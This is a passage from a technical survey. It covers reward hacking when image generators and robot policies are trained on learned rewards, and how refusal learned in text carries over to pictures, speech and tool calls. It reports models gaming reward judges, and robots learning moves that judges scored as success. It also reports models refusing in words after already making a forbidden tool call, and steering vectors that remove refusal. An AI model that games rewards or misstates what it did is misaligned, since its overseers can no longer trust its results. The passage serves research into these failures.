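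Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) show in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* how strong the style cue can be. They trained a small scoring layer on top of a frozen Qwen3-VL to prefer human captions to a model's captions of the same pictures. It scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance. They had more success with pairs of captions that differed in only one fact, such as "a red fence" and "a blue fence". Without human preference labels, the 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench and 81.0% on its hallucination questions.

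Even these pairs allowed a shortcut, because the two responses differed slightly in length in about a third of them. On the benchmark's safety and bias questions, where the correct answer can be identified by its length, the 2-billion-parameter version scored 99.8% and the 8-billion-parameter version scored 19%. The two versions had learned opposite preferences about length from the same kind of pairs.

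When two images are made from the same prompt, a score based only on the text is the same for both, so it can't affect which one a reward model prefers, but a score for attractiveness can. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) tested existing reward models trained on human preferences and reports that none was strong at both predicting those preferences and visual reasoning.

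## What changes when a reward is optimised over images or robot actions?

Even a reward model that takes the image as input can be a poor target for training. Reward hacking, raising the score without improving what it was meant to measure, happens in text, images and robotics. But two conditions that hold when a language model learns from a reward may not hold when the training is on images or movements.

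A language model draws each token at random from probabilities it has just computed, so the probability $\pi_\theta(y)$ of a whole answer $y$ is easy to calculate. Training also treats the reward $R(y)$ as a plain number:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R(y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

Each update makes high-scoring answers more likely relative to low-scoring ones. It doesn't use the reward's gradient, because that gradient would have to pass through a choice between discrete words.

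### When the reward's gradient reaches the pixels

An image generator such as Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in a series of steps, often 50. These steps are differentiable, and so is a reward model that scores the finished picture $x_0$. Direct reward fine-tuning therefore adjusts the generator's weights $\theta$ by the chain rule:

$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial\theta} = \frac{\partial r}{\partial x_0}\,\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial\theta}$$

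The first factor is how the score $r$ changes with each pixel, and the second is how each pixel changes with the weights. Following the gradient back through every denoising step takes a lot of computation, so DRaFT follows it through only the last few steps and AlignProp through a random number of them. ReFL estimates the finished image directly from a partly denoised one.

*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) argues that reward hacking on images resembles an adversarial attack, because an attacker would compute the same pixel gradient. Suppose that changing any one of the 150,528 pixel values in a small photograph by one brightness step changes the reward score by 0.0001. Moving every value one step in the direction that raises the score would add about 15, and nobody would notice the difference in the image. Moving each value one step up or down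 at random would typically change the score by only about 0.04.

The analogy is inexact because an attacker changes one picture within a small radius, while fine-tuning changes the weights behind every picture and has no such limit. Many small updates can therefore add up to obvious changes, such as oversaturated colours.

Kim and Sim call a reward sharp at an image if a small change to the image can lower the score a lot. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 to score highly on HPS, a model that predicts which pictures people prefer, and tracked scores from two other preference models, PickScore and ImageReward. Sharpness correlated at −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward. But they took these measurements as training progressed, and two quantities that drift in opposite directions will correlate even if neither affects the other.

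Their remedy replaces the reward with its lowest value in a small ball around the image, which they approximate with one gradient step:

$$\tilde r(x) = \min_{\lVert\delta\rVert<\rho} r(x+\delta) \approx r\left(x-\rho\,\frac{\nabla r(x)}{\lVert\nabla r(x)\rVert}\right)$$

A score that depends on a fragile pattern of pixels drops under this change, while a score that reflects the content should survive. The full method also perturbs the generator's weights in the same way, and it leaves the reward model itself unchanged. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on DrawBench, a varied set of prompts:

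| Training | HPS (training reward) | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.02 | 21.02 | −0.147 |
| AlignProp | 25.12 | 20.98 | −0.033 |
| AlignProp, flattened reward | 29.59 | 21.51 | 0.268 |
| ReFL | 31.08 | 21.57 | 0.536 |
| ReFL, flattened reward | 31.67 | 21.70 | 0.671 |

Kim and Sim illustrate the problem with a DRaFT run in which HPS rises while the other scores fall and the images look worse. The effect is only mild in the table's averages. PickScore drops slightly under AlignProp but ImageReward rises, and all three scores improve under ReFL even without flattening.

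Flattening also raises the training reward, so part of its benefit may come from better optimisation rather than from blocking an exploit. All three scores come from models trained to predict human preferences, and these models may share blind spots. A comparison by 17 human judges supported the method, but Kim and Sim consider 17 too few for definite conclusions.

### Artefacts without reward gradients

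Reward hacking also occurs with methods that don't use the pixel gradient, so that gradient can't be the whole cause. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) found reward hacking when they used reinforcement learning on Janus-Pro, which generates an image as a sequence of discrete codes, much as a language model generates text.

The experiments used four rewards: HPS, an object detector that checks for what the prompt requested, a VLM that compares the picture with the prompt, and HPS combined with the detector. With every reward, the pictures often contained artefacts such as distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

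The reward models mostly failed to penalise such faults. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each pairing a clean image with one containing artefacts for the same prompt. HPS scored the clean image higher in 53% of pairs. The detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. ImageReward was the most accurate existing model, at 68%. A generator can therefore produce artefacts with little loss of reward, whether or not it has access to the gradient.

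To address this, they add a reward from a VLM that detects whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts. They tuned the VLM's prompt on about 200 images, and the VLM scored 80% on the pairs. Adding this reward to HPS raised the pictures' average realism score, as rated by GPT-4o, from 0.45 to 0.58 for the smaller Janus-Pro and from 0.47 to 0.66 for the larger one.

Before this training, the smaller model scored 0.36 and the larger one 0.55. Training on HPS alone therefore made the smaller model's pictures more realistic by this measure and the larger model's less realistic. Some artefacts may be faults the models already had that the reward didn't correct. Janus-Pro also differs from a diffusion model in more than the training method. A cleaner test would train one generator on one reward, with and without the reward's gradient, and compare the pictures at equal reward.

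Text provides stronger evidence that the gradient isn't necessary. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large "gold" reward model stand in for human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its labels. In one experiment they generated $n$ answers and kept the one that a smaller model scored highest, without training the language model at all. As $n$ grew, the gold score followed a curve of the form

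$$d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers' distribution has moved from the original. The curve rises until $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and then falls. So selecting hard enough on an imperfect score can do harm in any modality. A differentiable image adds a direct way to find the pixel changes that the score overvalues.

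### Adding chance to a deterministic generator

Many newer image generators use flow matching, as the robot policy π0 does. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, adapted a reinforcement learning method from language models to them. The method, GRPO, generates a group of images for each prompt and compares each image's reward $R_i$ with the others:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

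It then makes the steps that produced images with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the steps that produced the other images less likely. This requires the probability of each step under both the current weights and the weights that generated the image.

Flow matching provides no such probability. During training, the network sees mixtures $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\,x_1$ of a picture $x_0$ and Gaussian noise $x_1$, and learns to predict the velocity $v=x_1-x_0$. Generation starts from noise at $t=1$ and follows the ordinary differential equation (ODE)

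$$dx_t = v\,dt$$

back to $t=0$. After the starting noise nothing is random. Each point has exactly one successor, so training can't make a different successor slightly more likely. The finished image does have a probability density, but computing it is expensive. Exploration suffers too, because the images in a group differ only through their starting noise.

Liu and colleagues therefore replace the ODE with a stochastic differential equation (SDE):

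$$dx_t = \left(v-\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\nabla\log p_t(x_t)\right)dt+\sigma_t\,dw$$

The last term adds fresh noise of strength $\sigma_t$ at every moment, which spreads the images out. The new term in the brackets contains $p_t$, the density of partly denoised images at time $t$. Because generation runs backwards in time, this term pulls images towards denser regions. The two effects cancel, so the images have the same distribution at every $t$ as under the ODE.

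The network was never trained to output $\nabla\log p_t$, but its velocity is enough to calculate it. Substituting $v=x_1-x_0$ into $x_t+(1-t)v$ gives exactly $x_1$, so the predicted velocity also yields the network's estimate of the noise in the image. For Gaussian noise, it follows that

$$\nabla\log p_t(x_t) = -\frac{x_t+(1-t)v}{t}$$

A computer simulates the SDE in finite steps, drawing each new point from a normal distribution with a known mean and variance. Suppose that, in one dimension, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the sampled point is 0.5. If an update moves the mean from 0 to 0.1, the point becomes $e^{0.18}\approx1.2$ times as likely. GRPO tends to make this kind of update when the step led to a good image.

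With this change and a restraint on how far the model may drift, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium improved from 63% to 95% on GenEval, which checks the number, colour and position of objects. Its accuracy at writing requested text in a picture rose from 59% to 92%. Liu and colleagues generated training images in 10 steps instead of the usual 40, which made training more than four times as fast. Adding too little noise slowed learning, while adding too much ruined the images and left no reward to learn from.

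He, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Neighbor GRPO*, keep the deterministic ODE and vary only the starting noise. From one noise vector $\epsilon^*$ they make a group of similar ones:

$$\epsilon_i = \sqrt{1-\sigma^2}\,\epsilon^*+\sigma\,\delta_i$$

The $\delta_i$ are new Gaussian noise, and the squares of the two coefficients add up to 1, so every $\epsilon_i$ is a normal starting point. The method picks one of the resulting paths as an anchor $x_\theta$ and assigns each path $x_i$ in the group the probability

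$$\pi_\theta(i) = \frac{e^{-\lVert x_i-x_\theta\rVert^2}}{\sum_k e^{-\lVert x_k-x_\theta\rVert^2}}$$

Increasing the probability of a high-scoring neighbour moves the anchor towards it. The generator never jumps between paths, so this probability is made up and used only to produce a useful gradient. He, Feng and colleagues show that SDE training does something similar, since the logarithm of a normal density is also a negative squared distance.

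Moving one image towards another relies on the continuity assumption, which is safest when the two images are close. When the images started from unrelated noise ($\sigma=1$), the training reward was 0.364 and a separate quality score was 3.05, compared with 0.375 and 3.14 at $\sigma=0.3$. Both scores were also lower when $\sigma$ was too small.

The fastest version of Neighbor GRPO took 45 seconds per training round, compared with 238 for an SDE method. In a study with 46 people, participants preferred Neighbor GRPO's images in 72% of comparisons with one earlier method and 61% with another.

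### What a KL penalty prevents

Flow-GRPO doesn't use the reward's gradient with respect to the pixels, but it still damages images if the generator can drift freely from the original model. Liu and colleagues normally limit this drift with a KL penalty. Without the penalty, the GenEval score still reached 95%, but a separate measure of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77. With the penalty, image quality was 4.01.

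GenEval's reward comes from rules about objects and colours. A blurred picture of four giraffes can satisfy these rules as well as a sharp one, so blurring need not lower the reward. Smoothing the reward around each image wouldn't fix this, because the reward has no term for overall quality. When the reward was PickScore, quality did not decline without the penalty, but different starting noise produced nearly identical pictures.

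Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that, in text, a KL penalty had roughly the same effect as stopping training early. Liu and colleagues report that it did not in their image experiments. Both findings can be right because Gao and colleagues compared gold scores at the same distance from the original model, while Liu and colleagues compared image quality at the same training reward.

A penalty on every image slows learning. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, apply it only to the roughly 10% of images whose training reward looks suspiciously high next to the scores of two other reward models. They also update the reference model during training and give extra weight to good images that differ from the rest of their group. The table shows results after 600 steps of training to write text in pictures:

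| Training | Text accuracy | HPSv3 (preference score) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No KL penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| KL penalty on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 |

A model trained with GARDO learns nearly as fast as one trained without a penalty and preserves the original model's image quality. HPSv3 is a fairer test of that quality than some of the paper's other measures, because two of those come from the same models used to select which images to penalise. On GenEval, GARDO only partially preserved quality, with an HPSv3 score of 9.27.

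He, Ye and colleagues also traced some of the damage to GRPO's formula for $A_i$, which divides by the standard deviation of the scores. If two images score 0.800 and 0.802, their advantages are −1 and 1, the same as if they had scored 0.2 and 0.8. Training then amplifies differences that may be noise in the reward model. Leaving out the division raised HPSv3 from 8.11 to 8.32 and barely affected text accuracy. This fault can arise in any modality where a reward gives similar outputs slightly different scores.

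### From simulated success to judging video

Flow-based robot policies lack step probabilities for the same reason as image generators. *π_RL* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests two ways of obtaining them on π0 and π0.5. Flow-SDE uses the conversion from Flow-GRPO but adds noise at only one randomly chosen denoising step per chunk of actions. Flow-Noise learns how much noise to add and calculates the probability of the whole denoising sequence. Averaged over four simulated benchmarks, π0's success rate rose from 51.1% to 78.7% with Flow-SDE and 80.3% with Flow-Noise, and π0.5's rose from 55.6% to 86.6% and 84.7%, respectively.

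Noise does more harm when it moves a robot arm. Before reinforcement learning, π0 completed 65.2% of one set of tasks without added noise, 62.3% with a little and 46.6% with a lot. But policies trained with more noise also improved more. After 100 updates, the policy trained with the most noise succeeded 98.1% of the time when tested without it, compared with 73.1% for the one trained with the least.

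The SDE also stops being equivalent to the ODE when steps are too large. With a single denoising step, the untrained policy succeeded 9.4% of the time using the SDE, which adds noise, and 63.8% using the ODE, which doesn't.

In these experiments a simulator supplied the reward, so the policy couldn't earn it by only appearing to succeed. On a real robot, someone or something has to judge the outcome, usually from video. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained VLMs to watch an attempt and score its progress from 1 to 5. They chose this scale because, in simulation, policies learned faster from progress scores than from a learned judgement of success or failure.

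Most robot recordings show successful demonstrations, so a judge trained on them learns little about failure. The researchers therefore created failed examples by pairing videos with different instructions. For example, they paired a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot with the instruction "clean the pot". They also cut videos short while keeping the instruction, so that the task looked unfinished. These changes make it hard to predict the score from the instruction or the video alone, a shortcut that much preference data for VLMs allows.

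On 2,831 attempts with human-checked labels, the 8-billion-parameter judge was off by 0.67 points on average, compared with 0.81 for GPT-5 and 0.91 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a robotics model. The 4-billion-parameter version had an average error of 0.85 with the altered examples and 1.45 without them.

Lee and colleagues then used three sources of reward to train a real robot arm, and tested each resulting policy 20 times per task:

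| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The more accurate judge produced better policies, as it also tended to in simulation. With 20 trials, though, the gap between 50% and 75% is only five attempts. A judge's average error also doesn't fully predict what happens in training. If a judge gives a 5 to ten of 1,000 failed attempts that all deserve a 1, its average error is 0.04, but a policy that learns to imitate those ten will earn the top score and always fail. A more direct test is to count the failures among the trained policy's attempts that its judge scored highest.

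In *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026), robot policies trained with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro as judges learned behaviour that the judges rated as progress or success, although the robot hadn't done the task. Judges are especially prone to this mistake when the camera doesn't show everything or when the scene differs from their training data. A policy that starts with random movements will produce many unfamiliar scenes.

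Their own judge, also a VLM with 8 billion parameters, compares recent frames with the first one, writes down what has changed and scores progress throughout the attempt. To give it examples of setbacks, the researchers added random movements to simulated demonstrations and played parts of real videos backwards. They measured progress in real videos by elapsed time, which is only approximate because a robot that pauses halfway through a demonstration still appears to advance.

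Robots learned 24 of 40 tasks when SOLE-R1 supplied the reward, and fewer than ten with any of the other judges tested, including RoboReward. The robots started from random behaviour and received no other reward or demonstrations. This is a harder test than Lee and colleagues' experiment, where the policy had already learned from demonstrations and could sometimes do the task. Not all the failures count as reward hacking, because a policy can also fail when its judge's scores are too uninformative to learn from.

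## Does refusal learned in text hold for images, speech and tool calls?

Refusal learned in text carries over well to spoken harmful requests, but less well when a picture supplies part of the request. A model that refuses in writing may still make the harmful tool call.

Developers teach models to refuse partly by training on preference pairs, like those used for reward models, and partly by having the models imitate refusals. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, used the second method on a small scale. They fine-tuned models on 80 harmful requests, each paired with a written refusal, and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers, which keep the model from learning to refuse everything. The requests and refusals were all text, so the training included no examples of how to handle images, speech or tool calls.

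### Finding a direction for refusal

A refusal direction is a difference between two averages. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, follow a method that Arditi and colleagues published in 2024. They record the residual stream at the last position of each prompt, just before the model starts to answer, and compute

$$r = \frac{\mu_H-\mu_B}{\lVert\mu_H-\mu_B\rVert}$$

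where $\mu_H$ is the average over harmful prompts and $\mu_B$ the average over harmless ones. Each layer has its own direction. Suppose activations have two coordinates and the averages are $(5,2)$ and $(1,2)$. The difference is $(4,0)$, so $r=(1,0)$ and only the first coordinate matters. A new prompt at $(4,7)$ has the value 4 along $r$, which is close to the harmful average.

To test whether the direction affects behaviour, researchers change this value while the model runs. If raising it makes the model refuse harmless requests, and setting it to zero makes the model refuse harmful ones less often, the direction has some influence on refusal. But the averages also reflect any other difference between the two sets of prompts, such as length or phrasing, and a model may represent harmfulness and the decision to refuse separately.

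Refusal training on text can carry over to other kinds of data only if the model represents the same meaning in the same internal region, whatever its form. If the model represents a pictured or spoken request where it would represent the written version, it should then refuse without further training.

### Pictures move requests towards the harmless side

Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, compared requests that include an image with versions in which a caption replaces the image. They trained a linear classifier at each layer of two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. In the middle layers, the classifier was right about 90% of the time on text. On the image versions, it labelled about 95% of the harmless requests and about 70% of the harmful ones as harmless.

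The researchers then measured which way the image shifts the average activation. The cosine similarity between this shift and the direction from harmful to harmless text was above 0.7 for harmful requests that the models answered and below 0.2 for those they refused. Even a blank picture moved activations towards the harmless side, so the shift comes partly from the presence of an image, regardless of its content.

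Their repair, ShiftDC, removes the part of the shift that lies along the direction $s$ from harmful to harmless text:

$$\hat{x} = x_{\text{image}} - \frac{(x_{\text{image}}-x_{\text{caption}})\cdot s}{\lVert s\rVert^2}\,s$$

The resulting activation has the caption version's value along $s$ and is otherwise unchanged, so this is activation patching of a single coordinate. On a benchmark with generated pictures, patching reduced LLaVA's harmful answers from 45.4% to 38.0% and left its score on a general perception test unchanged. Zou and colleagues also report that harmful and harmless image requests became easy to separate after patching, which is almost guaranteed because the value that separates them now comes from the captions.

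The behavioural results on the same benchmark are less clear. LLaVA gave harmful answers to 49.2% of text-only requests, slightly more than when the requests came with ordinary generated pictures. Across the five models tested, adding such a picture changed the rate of harmful answers by between −4.7 and +2.6 percentage points.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MMALIGNER*, found a much larger gap on 972 requests from the same benchmark. They selected eight categories of malicious request, which may explain part of the difference. The table shows how often each model refused:

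| Model | Text only | Text and image |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 41.6% | 0.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.0% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 76.2% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.0% | 57.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 69.0% | 46.9% |

Zhang and colleagues checked whether pictures conveyed the harmful requests less clearly, which could make them seem less harmful. Two models classified 97% and 98% of the harmful pairs as expressing the same intent. When the four open models didn't refuse an image request, 92% of their responses on average addressed the harmful intent at least partly, so they had usually recognized it.

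### A shifted input or a missing mechanism?

Two explanations fit these refusal rates. The mechanism that turns a harmful request into a refusal may still work, but images may keep requests from reaching it. Or the mechanism may not work at all when the input contains an image.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on harmless image requests. They took the refusal direction from text and pushed activations along it until the model refused, using 20 requests to find the typical size of push needed. Then they applied a push of that size to 50 harmless image requests in each of the four open models:

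| Direction of the push | LLaVA | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen2.5-VL | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards refusal | 78% refused | 68% | 92% | 82% |
| Away from refusal | 6% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Perpendicular | 4% | 18% | 0% | 0% |

Some of the success in the first row was guaranteed, because the researchers chose a push large enough to work on half of the first 20 requests. The comparison with the other two rows is more informative. Pushing along a direction computed from text alone makes the model refuse requests that include an image, while equally large pushes in other directions mostly don't. So the last stage, from the internal signal to the refusal, still works when there is an image. But the threshold didn't transfer, and the researchers had to estimate it again for image inputs.

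A model that answers a harmful image request may or may not have recognised the harm in the picture. Suppose harmful text requests have a value of 4 along the refusal direction, harmless ones have 0, and the model refuses anything above 2. If an image lowers every value by 3, harmful requests fall to 1 and the model answers them. Adding 3 to every image request would restore the refusals, and the model would still answer the harmless requests. But if the model doesn't recognise the harm, both kinds of request have the same value, so adding any constant that makes it refuse one kind also makes it refuse the other.

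Testing one constant correction on both harmful and harmless image requests would therefore distinguish a pure shift from a failure to recognise harm. ShiftDC doesn't provide this test, because its correction differs for each request and relies on a caption that already describes the image in text. Zou and colleagues also found evidence against a pure shift. A new classifier they trained directly on image requests was only about 65% accurate. If the image had moved all requests by the same amount, this classifier should have been as accurate as the one for text.

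That result comes from two older models. Zhang and colleagues trained the four models in their table to move harmful image requests past the refusal threshold while keeping harmless ones where they were. Refusals of harmful image requests rose to 99% on average, and general ability fell by less than 2%. After training on little data, the models could distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. They probably already contained much of the information needed to do this, though the training may have added some. The method covers only harm that words could also express, so it provides little evidence about pictures whose harm is purely visual.

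Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Awareness Injection*, look for the fault earlier, in the visual tokens. They report that these tokens are less similar to the embeddings of words such as "violence" when a model answers a harmful request than when it refuses. But they take the word embeddings from the model's embedding table, whose entries Krojer and colleagues found to be a poor match for visual tokens in general.

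### Harmful words and telling voices

Some voice assistants transcribe speech and pass the transcript to a text model. If the transcript is accurate, refusal should work as it does for typed requests. But this design discards accent, emotion and speaking style, as Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*. Other systems give the language model vectors or codes computed from the sound itself, so it can in principle use the voice as well as the words.

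*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight versions of such models in English and Chinese. When the words themselves were harmful, most models refused over 91% of plain requests, and it made little difference whether the requests were spoken or written. Gemini-3-Pro, though, refused more often in speech, rejecting 92.1% of requests in clean recordings and 82.5% in English text.

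The exception was secrets such as account numbers and API keys, which a model should not repeat or save on request. Gemini-3-Pro leaked them in 23.9% of cases when asked in text and 77.7% when asked in clean speech. Most of the open models leaked them in more than 60% of cases in both forms. The Gemini models' refusals therefore failed to transfer to speech, while the open models already had the problem in text. GPT-4o-Audio has no text result for comparison.

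Larger failures appeared when the words were harmless and only the sound signalled a risk. A child might ask how to use a power drill, or someone with slurred speech might ask how to start a car and drive off. The table shows how often the models mentioned the cue and then either gave a warning or declined:

| Cue | GPT-4o-Audio | Qwen3-Omni, reasoning version | Gemini-3-Pro | Text models, cue in writing |
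|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child's voice | 0.0% | 18.5% | 39.5% | 92.5% |
| Angry voice | 0.0% | 1.3% | 16.3% | 88.8% |
| Slurred speech | 2.7% | 25.9% | 76.1% | 100.0% |
| Child in the background | 0.0% | 49.3% | 42.5% | 99.5% |

For the last column, the researchers added a sentence such as "The speaker is a child" to the transcript and took the safest result from three text models. The leading speech models could usually identify the cue when asked directly. They often heard it but didn't act on it, even though they had been reminded that the right answer might depend on the speaker or the background.

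A cautious answer earns no credit unless it mentions the cue. Kimi-Audio, for instance, scored 0.3% on the child's voice but gave a direct answer only 33.3% of the time. The scoring rule doesn't explain GPT-4o-Audio's result, since it answered every one of those requests directly. Artificial speech doesn't explain the low scores either, because with human recordings of the same scripts, the average for a child in the background rose only from 19.2% to 21.6%.

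Part of the gap may arise because the text states the speaker's age outright, while the recording conveys it only through the voice. A closer comparison would use text that only hints at the age, perhaps by mentioning a school lunch, and models might overlook that too.

### Can researchers steer refusal in audio models?

An earlier result suggested that steering towards refusal fails with audio. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARSteer*, used a text-to-speech system to make spoken versions of 100 harmful requests and 100 similar harmless ones. From the resulting activations they computed two steering vectors, which they added to the model's activations while it answered:

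$$v_1 = \mu_{\text{harmless}}-\mu_{\text{harmful}}, \qquad v_2 = \mu_{\text{refused}}-\mu_{\text{answered}}$$

Both averages in $v_2$ cover harmful requests only. Adding these vectors mostly made the models comply more. On one set of spoken requests, Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers 27.5% of the time without steering, 75.5% with $v_1$ and 78.4% with $v_2$. For Kimi-Audio, the figures were 12.5%, 55.0% and 21.6%.

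The result for $v_1$ is not very surprising, because this vector points from harmful to harmless, the opposite of the usual refusal direction. Adding it makes the model represent a harmful request as harmless, which should produce fewer refusals in text too. The vector $v_2$ does point towards refusal, so its failure needs another explanation. It may be noisy, because the 100 harmful requests have to be split by how the model responded, and one of the two groups can be small.

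Lin and colleagues attribute both failures to the geometry of speech. In their two-dimensional maps, harmful and harmless speech are already separate in the earliest layers, while harmful and harmless text overlap at first and separate in later layers. They argue that speech therefore offers no valid path from one region to the other. But a difference of means requires only that the two averages differ, and a two-dimensional map can't show whether the model uses the space between the regions. Applying the same vectors to written requests in the same models would test the explanation more directly.

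Another vector worked much better. Lin and colleagues added the sentence "I cannot assist with that." to the text part of a spoken request and measured how the activations changed. From this change they removed the components prominent in harmless requests, so that the model wouldn't refuse those too, and used the remainder for steering. Harmful answers fell to 13.4% for Qwen2-Audio and 6.1% for Kimi-Audio.

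Foo and Lee found that a direction computed from speech can also affect refusal. They compared how likely the model is to begin its answer with a refusing word such as "Sorry" and with a complying word such as "Sure", and took the logarithm of the ratio. For harmful spoken requests, this log ratio averaged 6.85 in Qwen2.5-Omni, which corresponds to a refusing start being about 940 times as likely as a complying one. Removing the refusal direction at layer 16 of 28 lowered the log ratio to −0.25, so a complying start became slightly more likely than a refusing one. Removing the corresponding direction where the audio enters the language model changed the log ratio by only 0.013.

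The refusal direction transfers between text and speech. When the researchers computed it from written prompts and removed it during spoken ones, they got 99% of the effect of removing the direction computed from speech. In reverse, the speech direction had 73% of the text direction's effect on written prompts. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.76, so they are quite similar but not identical. Much of this model's machinery for refusing spoken requests seems to come from the text model inside it.

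Phrasing accounts for part of the measured effect. Only the harmless prompts came from templates. When Foo and Lee recomputed the direction with naturally worded harmless prompts, the effect at layer 16 fell from 7.10 to 1.79. The margin also covers only the first word. Removing the direction lowered the margin by similar amounts in four models, but the share of refusals that turned into harmful answers ranged from 75% in Qwen2.5-Omni to none in DeSTA2.5.

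All the speech in this study was synthetic, and most of it was a word-for-word reading of the written prompts. Foo and Lee note that the model may form something like an internal transcript and apply the refusal it learned in text to that transcript. This would also explain the results in *VoxSafeBench*, because a transcript would keep the harmful words that trigger a refusal but little information about whether the speaker sounds like a child.

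### Refusing in words while calling the tool

Refusal learned in text often fails to carry over to tool calls, even though they seem like an easier case than images or recordings. The model writes a tool call as text, usually a function name with some arguments, and the software around the model then searches a database, sends a message or places an order. The user's request can also be ordinary text, in which case only the form of the output is new.

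In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) counted cases in which a model attempts a forbidden tool call but refuses in its final written response. For example, a model asked for confidential patient records might query the clinical database and then write that it has to protect patients' privacy. The response looks safe even though the model has already run the query. They found such cases in all six models they tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The reported rates combine ordinary and adversarial requests, so they don't show how common the problem is in normal use.

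In some of these cases, the model may make a call to see what the data contains and refuse once it knows, which doesn't show a conflict inside the model. Cartagena and Teixeira still count the call as a violation because the tool descriptions label the data as sensitive.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, compared chat and tool versions of the same requests. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law and tested five models. They counted a tool call as unsafe if it broke one of 20 fixed rules, for example by requesting protected data or leaving out a required approval. The rules flagged 1.4–3.4% of runs on harmless requests, so false alarms can explain little of the result.

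Their main measure takes only the harmful requests that a model refused in chat and asks how many led to an unsafe call when it had tools. Under ordinary prompting, the share ranged from 10% to 52%. The last column below follows from their overall rates:

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, if refused in chat | Unsafe call, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
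| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

The third column would contain only zeros if refusal carried over completely, and the last two columns would match if it didn't carry over at all. Llama comes closest to halfway between these two cases, while Qwen's refusal in chat is a poor guide to what it will do with tools. Command R's figure is low mostly because it made tool calls for only 11% of harmful requests. All of those calls were unsafe.

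The tool prompts named specific tools and the chat prompts mentioned none, so the wording, as well as the availability of tools, may account for some of the gap. The system prompt also matters. With a neutral one, Llama made unsafe calls on 37% of the requests it had refused in chat, compared with 11% when the system prompt included a safety reminder. For Qwen, the reminder reduced the share from 63% to 39%.

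### What happens when researchers restore the signal?

Gupta and colleagues computed a refusal direction from the chat prompts and measured it again with tools present. The average value along this direction fell in every model except Llama. In all five models, a lower value predicted an unsafe tool call, with an AUC between 0.76 and 0.86 (0.5 is chance).

They then set the value in each tool run to its value in the matching chat run, the same kind of single-coordinate patch that Zou and colleagues used for images. This prevented 24% of unsafe calls in Qwen, 20% in Mistral, 34% in Command R and 13% in Llama. It prevented 90% in Gemma, but Gemma had made few unsafe calls before the patch. Most of the prevented calls were not replaced by safe ones. Of the calls the models still made, 80–96% were unsafe.

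So the direction seems to affect whether a model acts at all more than it affects how safely the model acts. Strengthening the signal further has the same drawback. In Qwen, the strongest setting that still produced coherent text reduced the share of harmful requests that led to unsafe calls from 54% to 24%, but tool use on harmless requests also fell from 66% to 48%.

A better refusal direction might have prevented more. When the researchers removed the direction during chat, refusals became rarer in Command R, Mistral and Llama, as expected, but more common in Qwen and Gemma. Removing a good refusal direction should also have little effect on harmless prompts, and only Command R's direction passed that check at the chosen layer. In Llama, the direction computed from chat had a cosine similarity of only 0.21 with the one computed with tools, so restoring the chat signal may have missed the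 relevant part of the activation.

Refusal training may also act mainly on the first words of an answer. In Foo and Lee's stored examples from Qwen2.5-Omni, all 300 refusals began with "I'm". Training that makes "I'm sorry" more likely than "Sure" doesn't necessarily make a tool call less likely, because a tool call begins with neither phrase.

### Training on written refusals sometimes reaches the call

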